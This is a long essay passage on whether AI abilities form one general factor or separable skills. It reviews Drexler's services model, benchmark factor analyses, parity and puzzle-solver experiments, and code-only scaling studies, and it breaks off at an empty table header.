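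*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the mistake to the report's neglect of foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and adapt to many uses. After reading the report, the post's author had pictured developers training a new model from scratch for every task in the economy.

Drexler's revised principle is that "Generality facilitates specialization", because developers can easily fit a general model to a limited role by fine-tuning it or writing instructions for it. This describes fairly well how companies use AI today. However, many of the resulting services are narrow only in how they are used, like the customer-service chatbot that can still write malware. The part of Drexler's proposal that has held up best doesn't require narrow tools.

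Drexler's proposal concerns how people organise AI systems, so finding that abilities rise and fall together in every model would not refute it. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson reads the proposal as depending on how lumpy tasks are. If valuable jobs come in large lumps, and lose much of their value when divided among several services, a collection of services would be a poor substitute for a single general system.

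### Specialisation as better engineering

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue for specialization with almost no appeal to safety. They begin by arguing that even people don't have general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen plays chess better than any other human, yet an ordinary computer can beat him easily, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that with enough time, memory and data, a brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That may be right, but it matters little here, because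 a system could fail at nearly every possible problem and still do both law and programming well.

The mathematical argument for specialization relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm beats all others on every possible problem. In this argument, a developer has a fixed amount of energy $E$. Dividing it equally among $n$ tasks gives each task $E/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, whereas a specialist can spend all of $E$ on one task.

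The theorem covers every possible problem, including a vast number that have no pattern. The problems that people write about share a lot of structure, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single model that does well on all of them. The budget argument assumes that learning one task doesn't help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. It does harm when the tasks compete for the network's capacity or require conflicting changes to its weights. Researchers call this negative transfer.

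A little calculus shows how both can happen. Suppose that a network trains on two tasks with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$. Each loss has a gradient, $g_1$ or $g_2$, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise that loss fastest. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights against the sum of the gradients, and the loss on task 1 changes by about

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + g_1\cdot g_2\right).$$

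The term $\lVert g_1\rVert^2$ is the improvement on task 1 from its own training, and the product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is the effect of training on task 2. If the product is positive, training on task 2 speeds up learning on task 1. If it is negative, it slows that learning, and if it is below $-\lVert g_1\rVert^2$, the network gets worse at task 1. The product may well be close to zero or negative for proteins and laundry, the paper's own example of two jobs that one AI shouldn't do. Whether the same is true of Python and Roman history has to be tested by experiment, because no general theorem can settle it.

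AlphaFold is again the main practical example. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins worse than a specialist, unless it developed specialised parts inside. That exception makes the claim hard to refute, because if a general model beat a well-funded specialist, they could answer that it must have specialised internally, as in models that send each input to a few of their many subnetworks. This might be true and interesting to an engineer, but users would still get all the subnetworks together, so the model would have none of the safety advantages of a narrow tool.

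They also accept computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They think future developers will need to know less about proteins but will still benefit from training a system specifically on them.

They propose that specialists still start with generic knowledge and then adapt quickly to particular tasks. The systems would acquire this knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from raw data by predicting some parts of it from others. Language-model pretraining is one form of this, although they prefer networks that predict a compact summary of a situation instead of the next token. So they object to the idea that one model should do everything, but not to the idea that a strong skill benefits from broad training. They don't discuss whether developers can remove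 that breadth afterwards.

Their actual goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. Such a system would be general-purpose under the Singapore Consensus definition, which counts what people can adapt a system to do. Narrow tools would be among the things it produces.

### Skills added one field at a time

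If laboratories improved models' skills in law, programming and medicine separately, each new model would be better at all three, and from outside it would look as if one general ability had grown. Andrew Ng, the founder of deeplearning.ai, describes something close to this in *large language models are general but not that general*. Ng's examples are the niche data and simulated practice environments described earlier, which laboratories prepare field by field. Ng notes that people generalise much more widely from far less text and practice. Ng wrote in December 2025 that a model trained on the whole public web still couldn't use simple websites reliably without this kind of specialised preparation.

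SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 companies that sell practice environments. Some hire developers to copy the interface of a site such as DoorDash or Uber Eats, so a model can practise ordering food. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls this "pre-baking" and presents a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them web browsing and Excel beforehand. If they won't, they lack an ability that every new employee has. Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the improvement on benchmarks to the billions of dollars that labs pay doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers. The dilemma is weaker than it looks, since a company might teach a model Excel because customers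 want it today, even if next year's models could learn it themselves. But the spending is hard to explain if a better predictor improves at everything without further work.

Ng's account offers an explanation of why abilities improve together without assuming a general ability. It is much weaker evidence that a model can have a strong skill without broad training. The laboratories add their specialised data to models already trained on most of the public web, and Ng credits that earlier training with making language models more general than previous systems. This practice doesn't show whether the same food-ordering training would work on a network trained on nothing else. Ng's account also doesn't cover removing breadth, or how much work requires it.

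Improvement in fields that nobody had targeted would be evidence against this account. Hundreds of copied websites are a tiny part of the web, so a researcher could compare an agent's performance on the copied sites and on sites it has never seen. Similar results would suggest that it had learned to browse in general, while a sharp drop on the unseen sites would suggest that it had learned a collection of separate tricks. Ng expects something in between, having granted in the letter that models generalise to a limited degree.

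### Why the best models are general anyway

In almost any field of language work, the best model is now a general one, which is a difficulty for all of these views. Willison (2026) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan on how unusual this is. The landmark systems of earlier decades, from the Perceptron to AlphaGo and AlphaFold, each served one purpose. Developers also trained language models for a particular purpose, but the result was general. If narrow training worked as well for language as it does for proteins, one would expect the best model for legal work to be one trained specifically for law.

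Defenders of narrow tools can argue that the leading models are general because general models attracted the most investment. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that shared software and benchmarks gave language models momentum, and that the field settled on them without searching widely enough for something better. They also argue that language models are fundamentally flawed because their errors compound. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the chance that $n$ tokens are all correct is $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 tokens, that chance is about 1 in 23,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't notice and correct its own mistakes. Models that reason at length do correct their mistakes, so the calculation is a poor reason to expect language models to fail.

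Aguirre's point about money is better. A company with a general model doesn't have to choose a sector, because it can try all of them at once. Suppose a general model costs \$1 billion to train and earns \$200 million in each of ten fields, for a profit of \$1 billion. A legal model that was just as good at law and cost only \$300 million would lose \$100 million, because it could sell only to that field. Nobody would build it, even though it was possible. *Keep The Future Human* suggests that limits on computation would change this calculation by making systems of smaller, more transparent parts the practical choice.

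But if the legal model cost \$50 million, it would make \$150 million, and some company would probably have built it by now. Programming is a harder case for defenders of narrow tools, because the market is so large that even an expensive specialized model could pay for itself. The success of general models is therefore some evidence that narrow training for language work is expensive compared with what one field will pay. It isn't evidence that narrow training fails, though the argument about money also gives no reason to think it works.

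## Whether abilities rise and fall together across models

Companies mostly build general models, so most of the models researchers can compare are general. Among these, a model that is strong in one subject is usually strong in others. Both sides of the argument accept this but disagree about the cause. The capability index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's relies on this pattern, and researchers usually check for the pattern with factor analysis.

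### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation measures how closely the scores on two tests follow a straight line. It is 1 if the scores fall exactly on a rising line, 0 if they show no linear trend, and negative if models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explained this.

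Researchers often summarise the correlations between tests with principal component analysis. They rescale each test's scores to have a variance of 1, then find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, called the first principal component. If it accounts for most of the total variance, one number per model is enough to approximate the full set of scores.

Suppose that five tests all correlate with one another at $r$. The first component then gives them equal weights of $1/\sqrt{5}$. The plain sum of the five scores has a variance of $5 + 20r$, from five variances of 1 and twenty correlations of $r$, so the component has a variance of $(5 + 20r)/5 = 1 + 4r$. The total variance of the five tests is 5, and the component's share of it is

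$$\frac{1+4r}{5}.$$

With five unrelated tests, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance in scores. If every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$, a share of 90% requires $r = 0.875$. A correlation of 0.5 gives 60%, which sounds like a dominant factor even though the score on one test then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in another.

Factor analysis is similar but describes only the variance that the tests share, leaving out whatever is peculiar to each test, such as an odd answer format. With either method, researchers must decide how many factors to keep. Most of the studies below use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in tables of random data of the same size.

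### How strong the pattern is

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiles published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people.

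Larger samples give somewhat lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both use data from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses a public leaderboard of open models and 19 puzzle-like tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

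| Study | Models | Tests | Largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |

Zhu's result is the most relevant to useful work because four of the twelve tests imitate paid professional work or tasks that require using software tools over many steps. These four tests correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and they didn't form a factor of their own.

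Earlier researchers disagreed more about the number of factors. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors across 29 models, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models and settled on two factors: a general one that covered every test and accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Zhu cites a 2026 study that found eight factors across 60 models, and points out that the count depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) shows this in a single dataset, where one factor explains almost 70% of the variance but parallel analysis allows up to three.

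A single factor that explains 80% or 90% of the variation in scores doesn't show that a set of tests has captured general intelligence. Almost any group of related tests will produce a share that high when some models are much better than others. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a first component that explains 95% of the variation among ten models on 23 tasks, all in cybersecurity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 81.5% of the variation among 83 models on creativity tests, and that share barely shrinks after a correction for abstract reasoning.

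### What fell in "the rise and fall of G"

The fall in Krakauer's title refers to the drop in the first component's share, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released over the following six months. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups. Krakauer thinks that laboratories had all been training larger networks on more text, and then began to diverge by adding tools, long chains of reasoning and extra training on code. If so, abilities had moved together partly because the laboratories were all using the same method.

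Seven models are very few, though, and the result could also have a simpler explanation. When scores get close to 100%, models differ less from one another, so accidents such as the wording of a question make up more of the remaining difference, which alone would lower the correlations. Krakauer also reports a share of 64% on four benchmarks for models released since September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor.

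Krakauer then subtracts the first component from every score and examines the correlations between the remainders. Seven of the ten are negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models trade one ability for another, such as knowledge for coding, but most of the pattern results from the subtraction itself. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero. Five quantities with equal variances that always add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the tests measure.

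Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlate at 0.59 after the subtraction, and school arithmetic and short programs at 0.53. This suggests two clusters of abilities in addition to the general factor, one for hard reasoning and one for carrying out routine steps.

### Scores that don't move together

The most striking exception in Krakauer's data is the correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test. Taken at face value, this means that programming skill has almost nothing to do with broad knowledge, which would support the case for narrow coding tools.

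The correlation of 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval is weak evidence. Only nine of Krakauer's models had scores on all six tests in that comparison, and with so few models, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. MMLU-Pro is also a recent test that mostly recent models have taken, and many of those already score near the top of HumanEval, so their HumanEval scores vary too little to correlate strongly with any other test.

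Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar exception when they gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, in which the model finds the missing piece of a visual pattern. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, though only six models had taken both. Nearly all the benchmarks in these studies consist of text, so the general factor may partly reflect skill with text, and reasoning about images may be a separate ability that the usual tests miss.

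Models from the same laboratory sometimes share strengths and weaknesses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, acknowledges that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. It cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. This profile was common among Claude models at the time.

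Later training can also improve one skill without improving the rest. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. One general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the scores best overall. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor, but size made almost no difference to the instruction-following factor. Instruction training raised scores on that factor by a very large amount and was associated with lower scores on the "soft reasoning" factor. The gain was very consistent across their repeated analyses, but the loss was much less consistent.

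Zhu tested this differently, by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting models' scores on it from their scores on the rest. For the four work-related tests, a single average predicted 77% of the variance, and three factors predicted 81%. The three factors lost this advantage with another family of prediction methods. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, though it misses a small amount of real structure.

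Models can be better at some kinds of task than others even when their abilities rise and fall together, because correlations compare models with each other and don't measure how hard each kind of task is. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents, taking the best result on each task. These best results averaged 0.97 for calling software functions correctly, 0.80 for programming and 0.57 for office work. A single general ability could produce this pattern if office work is harder, but so could separate skills that laboratories have developed at different speeds.

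### Size, date and overlapping tests

If laboratories improve models' coding and legal skills separately every year, scores on the two will still correlate strongly across several years of models, because both rise over time. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies for the same reason.

Several researchers have tried to remove this effect. Krakauer subtracted the score expected for each model's release date, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The average correlation was then about 0.71, which matches what the formula for five tests gives for a 77% share. Zhu made a similar correction, and the leading factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was so small that the drop could be due to chance. Kearns corrected for each model's number of weights instead of its release date, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

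Abilities are therefore still correlated among models of similar age or size, but less strongly. The remaining correlation could reflect a general ability. It could also come from differences between laboratories, since a team that is unusually good at cleaning data will probably improve its model's performance in both coding and law.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor an illusory stand-in for model size. The evidence is that the 72% factor split into factors of 41%, 36% and 14% in an analysis that took size into account. But that analysis also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which they improve. When Kearns rescaled the scores without accounting for size, the factors were 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling evidently split the large factor, and accounting for size had little effect.

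The one-ability view raises a deeper problem for all of these corrections. It holds that larger and newer models predict text better, and that better prediction improves every ability. If so, size and date are causes of general ability, and subtracting their effects would remove much of what researchers are looking for. That may erase the evidence for a general ability, although leaving the effects in exaggerates it. Zhu accepts that correcting for date removes some real progress.

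Even a perfect correction would leave open what the factor is. Dhar and colleagues trace the debate about general intelligence back to a dispute between Spearman and the psychologist Godfrey Thomson. Thomson argued that tests would correlate without any general ability if each drew on many small skills and the selections overlapped. If there were 100 small skills that varied independently, and each test used a random 80 of them, two tests would share about 64 skills and their correlation would be about $64/80 = 0.8$. With five such tests, the first component would account for 84% of the variance, even though the example includes no general ability.

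Benchmarks for language models overlap in this way. An exam question in law and a programming exercise both require a model to read a paragraph of English, identify the task, keep track of several conditions and answer in the right format. If coding well required 80 of the 100 small skills, training a narrow coding tool would be nearly as broad an undertaking as training a general model.

### What a few specialists would do to the correlations

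A more basic limitation is that the samples contain almost no narrow models. Krakauer's 39 models are major releases such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, all trained on broad collections of text. Zhu kept only models with scores on at least eight of thirteen benchmarks, and limited the main analysis to models with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the final set. These rules are sensible for studying general models, but they exclude narrow tools almost by definition. AlphaFold, for example, has no general knowledge score, so it can't lower the correlation between general knowledge and biology.

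Even the samples with thousands of models are less varied than they look. Hardy and colleagues warn that many entries on the open leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models. Versions of the same broadly trained model aren't independent tests of whether coding needs broad training.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Six general models and one coding specialist take three tests:

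| Model | Coding | Law | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| General 1 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| General 2 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| General 3 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| General 4 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| General 5 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| General 6 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Coding specialist | 85 | 5 | 5 |

The next table shows the correlations for the general models alone, then with the coding specialist added, and then with two more specialists added. One of these two scores 85 in law, the other scores 85 in biology, and each scores 5 in everything else.

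| Sample | Coding and law | Coding and biology | Law and biology | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 98% |
| With the coding specialist | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 67% |
| With all three specialists | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 38% |

Adding a single specialist reduces the correlation between coding and law from 0.97 to 0.10, even though the general models are unchanged. With three specialists, the first component accounts for 38% of the variance, not far above the 33% that three unrelated tests would give. A researcher who had seen only the general models might have concluded that a model can't be strong at coding without being strong at law, when the sample simply included no models built to be strong at coding alone.

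The example depends on the specialist being good at coding. If training on code alone could only produce a score of 15, the specialist would rank last in every subject, and the correlation between coding and law would be 0.98. So if we added narrow models to the real samples, the correlations would stay high if narrow training works badly and fall sharply if it works well. We can't tell from the existing samples which would happen.

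One small example with real models shows specialists changing this pattern. *BenchScope* (2026) examines results on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, for a group that includes models with extra training on code, such as Magicoder. The first component is general programming ability. The second separates code specialists from general models. If one model of each kind is picked at random, their scores on this component correctly show which is the specialist 94% of the time. The first component accounts for only 16.5% of the variance and the second for only 3.8%, but these shares aren't comparable with those above because the analysis treats individual tasks separately instead of using total scores.

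This shows that specialisation is visible in the factors when the sample includes specialised models. Every task in the collection is a programming task, so the result doesn't show that coding is separable from other subjects, or how well the specialists would do in law.

Hardy and colleagues' data cover several subjects and include models tuned for one field. Those models score lower on the general factor than their size would predict, but models with no training after pretraining score lower by almost the same amount, so the lower scores can't be attributed to specialisation. The tuned models also usually started as general-purpose models, so a strong skill in one of them wouldn't show that the skill could have developed without broad training.

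### A design that would bear on separability

To learn whether coding ability depends on breadth, researchers have to vary the breadth themselves and measure the effect on coding. They could train several networks of the same design and size, at the same time and with the same care, and vary only the mixture of text. They would train one network only on code and its documentation, and the others on the same code plus increasing amounts of law, history, biology and other subjects. They would then give every network the same tests in coding and in the other subjects.

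This comparison can hold fixed either the amount of code or the total computation. If every network sees the same amount of code, the broad ones train for longer, and the result shows whether the extra subjects help with coding at all. If every network gets the same total computation, each page of history replaces a page of code, and the result shows whether a developer who cares only about coding should include any history. The extra subjects might improve coding in the first comparison but worsen it in the second.

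The coding test would have to include both self-contained puzzles and problems that require some knowledge of the world, such as the income-tax program. A code-only network might match the others at sorting a list but fail at a task that involves tax brackets. Researchers would also have to repeat the training with networks of several sizes, since a small network may lack the capacity to learn history as well as coding, while a large one could learn history with little loss of coding ability.

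## Whether narrow training can produce a strong skill

### An experiment with ones and zeros

Michaud and colleagues ran a small-scale version of this comparison, using strings of ones and zeros instead of code and law. They varied how broadly they trained a network and then measured its skill at one target task.

The answer for each string is the parity of some of its bits, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are ones and 0 otherwise. Control bits at the start of the string determine which of the later bits, called task bits, count. In a small version with two control bits and four task bits, the first control bit could select the first and third task bits, and the second control bit could select the second and fourth.

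| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Ones among them | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1101 | First and third | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 1101 | Second and fourth | 2 | 0 |
| 11 | 1101 | All four | 3 | 1 |

Nobody tells the network which bits count. It has to learn that from strings paired with their answers.

The actual experiment had four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit selected its own four task bits, which made four simple subtasks. The target skill was combining all four subtasks. With all four control bits on, the answer was the parity of the 16 selected task bits.

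Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal numbers of examples from the four subtasks and the combination. Of these, 27 learned the combination within 2 billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. When the training data contained only the combination, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples, even though they had seen far more examples of it than the typical successful network.

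Parity gives no credit for being nearly right. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still can't beat a coin toss, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that also trains on the subtasks can find each group of four separately. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the parities of the four groups, the answer to the combination is

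$$y = p_1 \oplus p_2 \oplus p_3 \oplus p_4,$$

where $\oplus$ means "take the parity of these". One 16-bit problem has become four 4-bit problems, plus another small one that combines their answers.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first hidden layer computes the four parities and the second combines them. Networks with a single hidden layer did learn more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. But even these learned faster than networks trained on the combination alone, so the explanation can't be complete.

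This result may not apply to real skills. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad body of text. Most real skills are also easier to learn gradually than parity is. A network that has learned half of Python's rules predicts Python code better than one that has learned none, so training can improve the network a little at a time.

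The training was also broad only in a limited sense, because all the extra examples were parts of the target skill. The programming equivalent would be training on short programs as well as long ones, and any large collection of code already contains both. So the experiment is good evidence that a network may need training on the components of a skill, but it gives no reason to think that a coding assistant needs training on unrelated subjects such as Roman history.

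### Stories for small children

In 2023, language models with about 125 million weights could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English, even after extensive training. *TinyStories* (2023) introduced a collection of short stories that use only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million weights, trained on these stories, wrote several paragraphs of consistent prose with almost perfect grammar. Fluent writing evidently doesn't require wide knowledge if the subject is simple enough.

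GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, however, and GPT-4 graded the results. The small models were narrow, but they depended on existing broad models. Cost was probably the reason, since people could have written the stories themselves. Relying on a broad model would be harder to avoid in a field where few people can produce the examples that it can.

### Puzzle solvers with no language

Other researchers have trained networks without any language data. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) learned to solve very hard Sudokus from 1,000 examples. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into an even smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model.

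The smaller network keeps three things in memory: the puzzle, its current answer and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad six times, using the puzzle and the current answer, and then revises the answer once. It runs this cycle three times in each round of improvement, for up to 16 rounds. This repetition accounts for much of the network's accuracy. In the same comparison, a network with 27 million weights that answered directly solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

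A later version, InfiLoop, comes from Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. They noticed that the Tiny Recursive Model often spoiled its own correct solutions if it kept running. Of the Sudokus that both networks solved, it had lost 19.7% after another 36 updates. InfiLoop learns how far to move towards each new proposal:

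$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,(z_t - h_{t-1}).$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's state after step $t$, $z_t$ is the new proposal, and $\gamma_t$ is a number between 0 and 1. Once the network has solved a puzzle, $\gamma_t$ stays close to zero, so the network keeps the solution.

| Network | Weights | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
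| Tiny Recursive Model, with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, without attention | 5–19 million | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |

(Attention is a component that lets a network choose, from the input itself, which positions to combine.)

These tools are very narrow. Researchers train a separate network for each kind of puzzle, and the version of the Tiny Recursive Model that does best at Sudoku can't solve a single maze. The early-2025 language models in Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison scored zero on both kinds of puzzle. A network can therefore learn a difficult kind of step-by-step reasoning from a thousand examples without any general knowledge.

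Jolicoeur-Martineau got more training out of the examples by making 1,000 altered copies of each Sudoku, shuffled in ways that keep to the rules. For the ARC puzzles, the changes included swapping colours, rotating and reflecting, and the network's final answer was the most common one across the altered copies. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) describes the network's strong results as depending on these techniques. The method works because people know exactly which changes leave a puzzle essentially the same. It would be much harder to make a thousand altered copies of a contract and be sure that each one still had the same legal effect.

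The ARC columns also call for caution. In these puzzles, the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. Tiny networks compared well on these puzzles too in 2025, because DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, scored only 1.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

General models have since overtaken them. The agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 87.22%. They are built on an open language model with 176 billion weights, and they write programs for the transformations and test them. The winning score in the competition was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The scores come from different sets of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but that can hardly explain a gap between 13.6% and 87%.

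Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices in design and training, so breadth alone doesn't explain it. Still, the language model had the obvious advantage of already being able to program. It could express a rule it had never seen as a short piece of code, while the tiny networks had to learn everything from the grids.

### Code without prose

Code is a more useful kind of restricted text than children's stories. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on public code alone, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion weights and 2 to 128 billion tokens. They then measured the loss on a company's private code. One formula that fits their results well is

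$$L = 0.219 + \frac{534}{N^{0.485}} + \frac{76.1}{D^{0.298}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Both fractions shrink as models and datasets grow, and the loss kept falling throughout the range they tested. Learning to predict code from code alone doesn't stall in the way that learning a 16-bit parity did.

It does take a lot of code. Luo and colleagues also trained three models with the same larger amount of computation, divided differently between weights and tokens. The best of the three was trained on 150 tokens per weight, whereas the usual recommendation for ordinary text is about 20. Luo and colleagues think this is because code is repetitive, so a model has to train on a lot of it to encounter anything new.

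They then repeated all 117 runs with 30% ordinary text in the mixture, and again with 70%. They compared models trained on the same amount of code, so the text was in addition to the code rather than a replacement for some of it. This is close to the first of the two comparisons proposed above. The text helped very small models trained on little code. At 31.6 million weights, the mixture with 30% text did better than pure code up to about 300 tokens of code per weight. At 940 million weights, pure code gave the lower loss regardless of the amount of code.

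The advantage in the smallest models seems to be extrapolated from fitted curves, because 31.6 million weights is well below the range of sizes that Luo and colleagues say they trained. The result for larger models is better supported. Those models predicted code slightly worse after training on additional prose, which is some evidence against the view that good coding needs broad training.

Loss is a poor measure of the abilities most likely to need breadth. Most tokens in a program are syntax or routine code, so the few that depend on knowing a tax threshold or a drug dose hardly affect the average. Customers also write their requests in English, and a model with low loss on code may not understand them.

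Training on more than one programming language can help even when adding prose doesn't. Another paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), compared two ways to train a model on 128 billion tokens. The model either saw 64 billion tokens of one programming language twice, or saw them once, with 64 billion tokens of a second language added afterward or mixed in. For most languages with little code available, adding the second language improved performance in the first.

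### When fields help each other in pretraining

Luo and colleagues studied what happens when text is added to the code, but a developer with a fixed budget has to cut something else to make room for that text. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, using a collection of about 10 trillion tokens. They trained some models on the full mixture and others on versions without either the standalone programs or the mathematics, replacing the missing data with more of the rest.

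Including the programs greatly improved coding, as expected, but lowered mathematics scores by an average of 14.38%. Scores on school arithmetic barely changed, while scores on olympiad problems fell by 47%.

Including mathematics in the training data raised scores on competitive programming problems from Codeforces by 37%, but lowered them by 17% on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about what short programs do. Competitive programming relies heavily on algorithms and symbolic reasoning, so training on mathematics may teach some of the skills it requires, much as training on the simple subtasks did for parity. A developer building a tool for competitive programming would therefore have a reason to include mathematics, but it would be better to use those tokens for other data if the goal were to do well on CruxEval.

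Earlier researchers had mostly found that code improves reasoning. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pooled results from existing models, found that reasoning in natural language was best when code made up 15–25% of the training data. Zhao and colleagues think the disagreement is partly about what counts as code. Some earlier work included web markup, which usually surrounds ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues removed only bare programs, and they trained all of these models on pages that mix code with explanation. The benefit that others attributed to code may have come from the explanations.

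Two other results fit this account. When Zhao and colleagues replaced some of their mathematical text with more clearly structured derivations, without increasing the total, mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average and programming scores fell by only about 1%. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) found that adding a large and varied collection of reasoning examples to pretraining raised mathematics scores by 28.4% and code scores by 9%, while a smaller, higher-quality collection helped only modestly. Variety seems to matter, but in these cases the variety was in worked reasoning, not general knowledge.

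Code may also displace knowledge of the everyday world. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models whose training data was 25%, 35% or 45% code. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on more code tended to score lower on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday scene (a correlation of −0.94), and somewhat higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51). Both correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only three proportions of code. Zhao and colleagues found a fall of 2.39% on HellaSwag, which would matter little to somebody buying a coding assistant.

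### Reinforcement learning in a single field

Developers make most specialist models by taking a general model and training it further in only one field. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, as the base. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. In another run, they used 5,000 ordinary chat requests, and a second model scored the responses by how much people would probably like them.

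| Later training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Short programs (HumanEval) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
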